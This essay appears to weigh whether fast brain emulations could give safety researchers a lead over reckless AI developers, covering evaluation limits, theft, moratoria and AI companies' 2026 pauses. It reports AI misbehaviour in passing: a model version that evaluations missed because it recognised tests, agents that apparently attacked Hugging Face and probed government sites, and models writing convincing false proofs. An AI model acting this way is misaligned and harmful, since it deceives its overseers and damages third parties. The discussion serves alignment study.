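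Some AI results of 2026 came with more assurance than others. Timothy Gowers had worked on his two problems himself, so he could judge the answers. OpenAI, by contrast, announced ten advances made by its own model. Outsiders or a proof assistant need to check such claims, since Bowkis and colleagues cite cases in which language models wrote convincing but false proofs.

Bowkis and colleagues call work like this crisp, meaning that experts agree on what counts as success. They call other work fuzzy, and are most concerned with fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is reliably wrong. In their account, alignment research ultimately produces an estimate of the chance that the next AI system is secretly pursuing its own goals. No test measures this directly, because nobody can safely put the system in a position to do great harm and see whether it does. Researchers instead measure substitutes,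 such as how honestly the system answers questions, and must judge how much these tell them about its goals.

Researchers also have to combine evidence from many studies, which can share the same mistake, just as reviewers can. Ten studies that rest on the same false assumption about how AI systems work could all miss an AI's hidden goal, even if each was carefully done and correct about what it measured. A proof assistant could check the arithmetic in such studies but not the assumption.

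The system may also behave well because it recognises a test. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* cites a case in which Anthropic's automated evaluations missed severe misalignment in a version of a model saved during training. That version was strongly inclined to take part in a simulation of the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. People found the problem because the real attack had prompted someone to build the simulation.

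Bowkis and colleagues list reasons why the mistakes of AI agents would be harder to find than those of people, but these reasons don't all apply equally to emulations. Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be ones that people miss. Agents also make mistakes that a person would not make, such as naming a file "scheming_test" where the model under test can read it. Emulations would make human mistakes, and nobody would have trained them for approval, unless the project kept restarting the copies whose work it liked best.

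Emulations would share other problems with AI agents. Agents with the same weights and training data tend to make the same errors, as copies of one person would. Agents can also produce more research than people can read, and so could emulations. If 100 emulations each wrote two papers a year for 4,000 subjective years, an outside person reading one paper a day would need about 2,200 years to finish. The people responsible for the project would have to trust most of the research without reading it, or rely on other emulations to check it.

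### Testing one generation at a time

Many alignment researchers hope to avoid this problem by having each AI system help align a slightly more capable successor, so that evidence from one system still applies to the next. In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike, who worked on the weak-to-strong experiment, expects progress towards automated alignment researchers to be gradual enough for safeguards to improve along with the models. He accepts that the bottleneck may become tasks that nobody can evaluate reliably, such as judging which research is worth doing. His remedies include training models on examples of good judgement, or letting them try many things and repeat the most interesting results.

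How much this plan would delay emulated researchers depends on how many generations of AI separate today's models from dangerous AI. Developers who ignore safety have to train those generations too, so the careful project falls behind only by the time it spends running tests and thinking about the results. Suppose there are ten generations, each needing a month of tests and a year of thought. At human speed, the careful project would finish nearly eleven years after a reckless one. At 1,000 times human speed, each year of thought would take about nine hours, and the total delay would be ten months and four days. So even if alignment depends on experiments at every stage, fast researchers would need a much smaller lead, though in this example it would still be at least ten months unless they found shorter tests.

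Bowkis and colleagues doubt that evidence from today's models would apply where it matters most, to systems that understand the tests better than the testers do. Today's models are mostly weaker than people, and their misbehaviour is often easy to catch because they state their intentions in their written reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. A method that works on them may fail on more capable systems, and researchers could discover the failure only after releasing a misaligned system.

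Small steps therefore make theory more useful, since trust in the next system has to rest on something other than past tests. A century of thought about why training produces one set of goals and not another might justify that trust, or it might produce a theory as mistaken as the aether. The emulated researchers could first run experiments on existing models where their theory and its rivals predict different behaviour. They would still have to test the last generation after training it. During that month, the project would have a possibly dangerous system on its own hardware, and the people guarding it would have to stay vigilant for 82 subjective years.

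## Whether the leaders would keep their lead and wait

A few years' lead can become thousands of years of safety research only if the leading project keeps its emulations to itself and its owners hold off on building powerful AI while that research goes on.

If the nearest rival is one year behind, a project running at 1,000 times human speed has 1,000 subjective years in which nobody else has fast researchers. If someone steals a copy of an emulation after a week, the project has had only 19 subjective years. But *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that emulations on current hardware would run at most about five times faster than people. A simulated brain advances in steps of 100 microseconds of simulated time, and every chip has to finish its share of the work and exchange signals before the next step begins. At ten times human speed, each step would have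 to finish within 10 microseconds, but the arithmetic alone takes about 11.

| When a rival gets emulations | Leader's subjective time alone at 1,000 times human speed | At 5 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| After four years | 4,000 years | 20 years |
| After one year | 1,000 years | 5 years |
| After a month | 82 years | 5 months |
| After a week | 19 years | 5 weeks |
| After a day | 2.7 years | 5 days |

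The leader still has some time once a rival has emulations, because the rival has to put them to work. Let g be the calendar time before the rival gets them. Suppose the rival then needs R years of thought and E years of waiting to build dangerous AI, and runs its emulations at r times human speed. A leader running at speed s has, in subjective years,

s(g + E + R/r)

Suppose a thief takes a copy after a week and needs 20 years of thought and no waiting. If the thief can also run emulations at 1,000 times human speed, the leader has 39 subjective years in all. If the thief has a tenth of the computing power and can run them at only 100 times human speed, the leader has 219 years. If the thief also needs a month-long training run, the leader gains another 82 years in either case.

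The stolen emulation would be a person, who might refuse to help the thief. But the thief could restart the copy as often as necessary and tell it a different lie each time, just as Salamon's project would restart its own emulations to test them.

### Stolen computers and the date of arrival

Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg conclude in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014) that much depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. If owners can keep control of their processors, emulation looks comparatively safe. If thieves can easily take processing time, its arrival is more likely to destabilise relations between states. In the formula, stolen processing time raises r. A thief who broke into enough machines to go from 100 times human speed to 1,000 would cut the leader's 219 years back to 39.

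They tentatively recommend developing emulation in the open, with published methods and free software, if the computers running emulations can be kept secure. If insecurity is deep and unavoidable, they think openness may be more dangerous. A project that relies on its lead could not follow this advice, because publishing working software would reduce g to zero and leave the leader with only its hardware advantage.

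Eckersley and Sandberg also think it safer for emulation to arrive sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. In a separate, simple simulation by Sandberg of when emulation might arrive, it cannot come before computers can simulate a brain in enough detail. Scanning and neuroscience have to be ready too, and *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* notes Bostrom's point that the order in which these technologies mature affects how much warning people get. If computing power comes last, everyone can watch the first slow emulations speed up, whereas if neuroscience comes last, powerful chips will already be available to run the first emulations. With the world's AI computing power doubling every seven months, a six-year delay would let the first emulations start at about 1,000 times the speed, given the same share of the world's chips.

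Eckersley and Sandberg's preference for a slow start conflicts with the hope for centuries of safety research, because a slow start would give the first project few subjective years. A fast start would give it many, but that is the abrupt change they worry about. They also suggest, less confidently, that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them may be safer, because more emulations would then exist from the beginning. That would presumably make it harder for the copies of one or two people to dominate.

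### Waiting for an answer from outside

A leader that wanted to act responsibly would ask a government before taking a dangerous step. If the government took three months to decide, emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would wait 250 subjective years. Even if it answered the next day, they would wait 2.7 subjective years.

The project could stop its emulations while it waited, so that they didn't live through the delay. For a project with a year's lead, that would use up a quarter of the lead and leave 750 subjective years. The project could also ask officials to write rules before the research began, setting out what the emulations may do depending on what they find. But after a century or two of work, the emulations would probably face questions the rules didn't cover.

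Governments could employ emulated officials who think as fast as the researchers. But elections, courts and parliaments would still run at the usual speed, so those officials would make decisions for centuries of their own time before voters could remove them.

### Help for rivals before the first emulation

A project could lose its lead before it had a single emulation. Bostrom worries that emulation research could spill over into neuromorphic AI. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation, he writes that this research would probably produce a crude, distorted, roughly human mind before a proper emulation, and that the spillover would probably come even earlier.

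*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on LessWrong, goes further. Its author agrees that a faithful emulation would be very helpful and would accept the risks of running one, but sees harm in partial emulations, which reproduce only some of what makes human brains capable. An accurate long-term model of a single neuron would count, and so would the tools for making one. The author thinks solving nearly all the problems of emulation would be very good, but solving anywhere from 5 to 95 per cent of them would be bad. A research programme that makes progress is much more likely to end up in that range.

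The essay considers several ways to avoid this. A single secret project could develop a human emulation without publishing anything, but the author doubts that such a large, long project could avoid leaks. Engineers could try to copy the brain without understanding it, but they would be able to copy a piece of cortex before a whole brain, and AI developers could enlarge that piece and train it. Or the project could leave out the slow changes that let a brain learn. That would keep the most dangerous knowledge from spreading, but the emulation would be accurate for perhaps 30 seconds and about as useful as a present-day language model. AI companies would have a strong interest in the partial results. The author cites Flourish, which has $500 million in funding and a neuroscientist who wants to find the brain's "core algorithm".

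Readers raised several objections:

- One argued that AI companies have no trouble making progress without brain research. If governments ban AI research, a leak does little harm, and if they don't, the companies will build superintelligence anyway. The author answered that a ban would be hard to maintain because people can discover new algorithms with little computing power, and emulation research would be a way of discovering them. The plan also assumes that an emulation can do things that AI companies' systems can't, so the project must at some point put a new ability into a computer.
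- The same reader would start with flies and mice, whose emulations could never run out of control. The author was worried about what other people would do with a mouse cortex once they could enlarge it.
- The reader also pointed out that researchers can already see every activation inside a language model without understanding how it thinks, so a scan of a brain might teach them equally little. This is a good reason to doubt that scanning would produce a theory of intelligence. The author's worry doesn't depend on a theory, since developers could train a copied component without knowing how it works.

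The most detailed reply came from a commenter who favours connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring. The commenter thinks the cortex runs one fairly uniform learning algorithm, which laboratories have studied for decades, so a complete wiring diagram would add little that AI developers could use. Human kindness and other innate drives depend on a different part of the brain, made of a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with its own function. Researchers characterise about ten of these groups a year, so covering them all would take centuries. A wiring diagram would show which groups to study first, which might help people build an AI with humane motives.

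The author was unsure about connectomics and said the argument was aimed at projects that set out to emulate a human. But the author distrusted the general claim that a project will help alignment more than it speeds up AI, because people had made that claim before with bad results and funders could not tell the good cases from the bad. The commenter thought each case should be assessed separately, treating any speedup of AI as a large but not unlimited harm. They agreed that their disagreement might really be about how much delay to give up for a better chance of solving alignment.

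*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research before AGI would bring AGI forward by about a day, and would bring emulation forward by about nine days once AGI existed. The one-day estimate assumes that neuroscience contributes little to AI and that emulation is a small part of neuroscience. That is reasonable for a small programme, but the estimate is of little use for judging a project that came close to succeeding, which is the case the net-harm essay is about. A programme that achieved little would do little harm, but it would not produce fast researchers.

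### Emulations altered step by step

Even a project that reached human emulation might not have a faithful copy. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that the rules by which neurons change over hours and days are the hardest to get right, and that small errors in them could matter a great deal. Antidepressants change how people process emotion, and a difference of one amino acid in a single enzyme measurably affects how they think. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might be like the original person after years on a drug, with a different personality and different ways of learning. The net-harm essay raises a related concern about using machine learning to fill gaps in the data. It is much easier for training to find something that works than to find what the human brain does, so filling gaps this way makes the emulation more capable without making it much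 more human.

*Superintelligence 27* notes that preserving a person's values might require a more accurate copy than producing a useful worker would. A company that sells the emulation's work would have little reason to pay for the extra accuracy.

Deliberate changes would then accumulate. *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* argues that emulations stop being emulations and become neuromorphic AI once people have changed and improved them enough. The paper predicts that something more productive would replace emulations almost as soon as they exist, so human emulation might never be a recognisable stage. No particular change would mark the boundary, which makes it hard to write a rule against crossing it.

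Each change to an emulated researcher may need years of subjective time to test, because a change in somebody's values may not show sooner. Suppose a project makes 50 changes, one after another, and observes each new version for ten subjective years. At 1,000 times human speed, this takes six months. A rival that observed each version for only six subjective weeks would finish in about two days. The careful project would therefore need a lead of about six months just to alter its own researchers safely. Without that lead, the rival would have a mind at least as capable first, but would know far less about what that mind wanted.

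### The second transition

Like Salamon, Bostrom expects AI designed from scratch to follow emulation. He thinks this second transition might go better than a direct transition to AI, partly because emulation would lengthen the leader's lead, so the same group could go on to develop AI with little interference. But he qualifies the other advantages of emulations. People understand ordinary human behaviour better than they would understand the behaviour of altered emulations, and engineers could design an AI to be easy to understand. He also doubts that human nature is an ideal model, since people are often not very nice.

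Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, compares three routes to advanced AI and disagrees with Bostrom about the order.

| Route | What developers need most | Eth's view of its safety |
|---|---|---|
| AI designed from scratch | Computing power and AI research | Easier to align than a brain-like design, but has no human values unless its makers supply them |
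| Neuromorphic AI | Computing power and a conceptual understanding of the brain | Least safe, because its design is messy and it has no built-in compassion |
| Emulation of a particular person | More computing power and detailed knowledge of the brain | Safest, because the copy keeps the person's values |

Safety therefore follows a J-shaped curve as AI becomes more similar to the human brain, falling as designs become messier and then rising steeply for a close copy of a person. Bostrom also ranks neuromorphic AI last, but Eth infers that Bostrom would prefer designed AI to come first, to avoid a second transition.

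Eth accepts that the second transition would be the larger danger, but thinks emulations would handle it better than people would. They could think faster, and if the first people scanned were intelligent and ethical, they would be well suited to the job. They could also supply human judgements for an AI to learn from. A person who can rate 100 of an AI's answers in an hour could rate 100,000 if emulated at 1,000 times human speed. Eth adds that if such a team could not build a safe AI, ordinary people would be even less likely to. This is probably true, but it compares two groups that both go ahead with building AI, so it does not show that people without emulations would do worse by waiting.

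Eth also argues that a bad emulation would be less dangerous than a bad designed AI, because the world already contains seven billion human-level minds and none has taken over. Like Salamon, he expects psychology to help with screening, and like Turchin, he expects the brain's messiness to slow self-improvement. But those seven billion minds all think at the same speed. An emulation thinking 1,000 times faster would have almost three years to plan for each day its opponents had, and could run as many copies of itself as it had chips for.

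To favour emulation over neuromorphic AI, Eth recommends work on nanoscale probes, tiny devices that would record signals from inside living brains. He thinks emulation is unlikely without them. Under Eth's forum post about the paper, one commenter replied that biologists usually study very small things in other ways, such as with electron microscopes and DNA sequencing. Another proposed gradually replacing the brain with an implant that takes over its functions. Eth answered that this would require a very detailed understanding of the brain, and that without it the result might be closer to neuromorphic AI. The probes would also give neuroscientists the knowledge that neuromorphic AI needs, so his recommendation works only if emulation depends on the probes more than neuromorphic AI does.

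### One leader or a market

Eth's hope of scanning ethical people assumes that somebody can choose whom to scan. Hanson forecasts that market competition would determine this instead. Once renting an emulation cost less than hiring a person, companies would copy whichever emulations earned the most, and emulations would soon do nearly all the work. Anyone with money could buy speed, so no project would have centuries of subjective time to itself.

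Eth draws mixed conclusions from Hanson's forecast. Hanson expects typical emulations to be smarter, more patient and less prone to mistakes than people today, which should help with alignment. He also has weaker evidence that they would be more law-abiding, better at cooperating and more concerned with preparing for disasters. But their economy would be much more competitive than today's, so firms might treat safeguards on AI as a luxury. The forecast also requires emulation to arrive long enough before designed AI for the new economy to settle.

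Competition would matter even if nearly every firm were careful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each firm with fast emulations has a 1 per cent chance each month of deciding to build dangerous AI. With 50 independent firms, the chance that at least one decides to do so in a given month is 39 per cent. Running at 1,000 times human speed, each of that firm's emulated researchers could put 82 years of thought into the work in a month.

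Having a single leader also carries risks. One reader of the net-harm essay argued that emulations able to improve themselves would produce extreme inequality, and that powerful groups have rarely treated weaker ones well. A leader with a thousand years of private research could probably stop everyone else from building dangerous AI, but it could also stop them from removing it from power. In a market, competing firms would limit what any one of them could do, but a firm that waited would risk losing its lead to the others.

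### Whether companies wait when they are ahead

Fast emulations make waiting more worthwhile for a leader that cares about safety. Suppose that AI built by the leader now would have a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, that the rival's would have a 60 per cent chance, and that the rival has a one-in-twelve chance of finishing first in any month. Waiting a month then adds 2.5 percentage points of risk (a twelfth of the difference between 60 and 30). Waiting is worthwhile if a month of safety work lowers the leader's own risk by more than that. A month of research at ordinary speed might not be enough, but fast emulations could do 82 years of research in that month, which could be.

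Whether the leader waits depends largely on how dangerous it thinks its rivals are. If it thought a rival's AI would be no more dangerous than its own, waiting would not add to the risk, and the leader would lose only money and power. But each project is likely to think itself more careful than its rivals, which would make it less willing to let them catch up.

A universal agreement to stop would remove this pressure for as long as it lasted. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that emulation would probably take a year or more to develop after AGI, and that improving emulations into a safe superintelligence could work only if everyone else stopped improving AI. If such a moratorium had a one-in-twelve chance of collapsing each month, it would have about a 35 per cent chance of lasting the year. The paper's rough guess is that there is only a 1 per cent chance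 both that emulations would be useful and that the world would agree to a moratorium.

Once the emulations existed, whether the moratorium lasted long enough would depend on how fast they ran. At 1,000 times human speed, they would do a century of safety research in about five weeks, and the moratorium would have a 90 per cent chance of lasting that long. At five times human speed, the same research would take 20 years, and the moratorium would almost certainly collapse long before then.

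AI companies' conduct in 2026 gives some idea of how a leader would behave. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Axios reports in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks in August after it found that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI began releasing a more powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

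Later that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it, but the other two steps require rivals to agree. OpenAI then stopped training its latest models after what the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) describes as further misbehaviour by its agents. It said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards.

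These companies did stop, but mostly after something had gone wrong, and each stopped only its own work. Emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would have had 38 subjective years during the August pause, so even pauses this short could matter if the emulations spent them on safety. Anthropic's revised policy fits the hope that a company with a large lead would use some of it to be careful. But the company would have to know that it was ahead, and if a theft went unnoticed for a month, its emulated researchers would spend 82 subjective years wrongly believing that nobody else had a copy.
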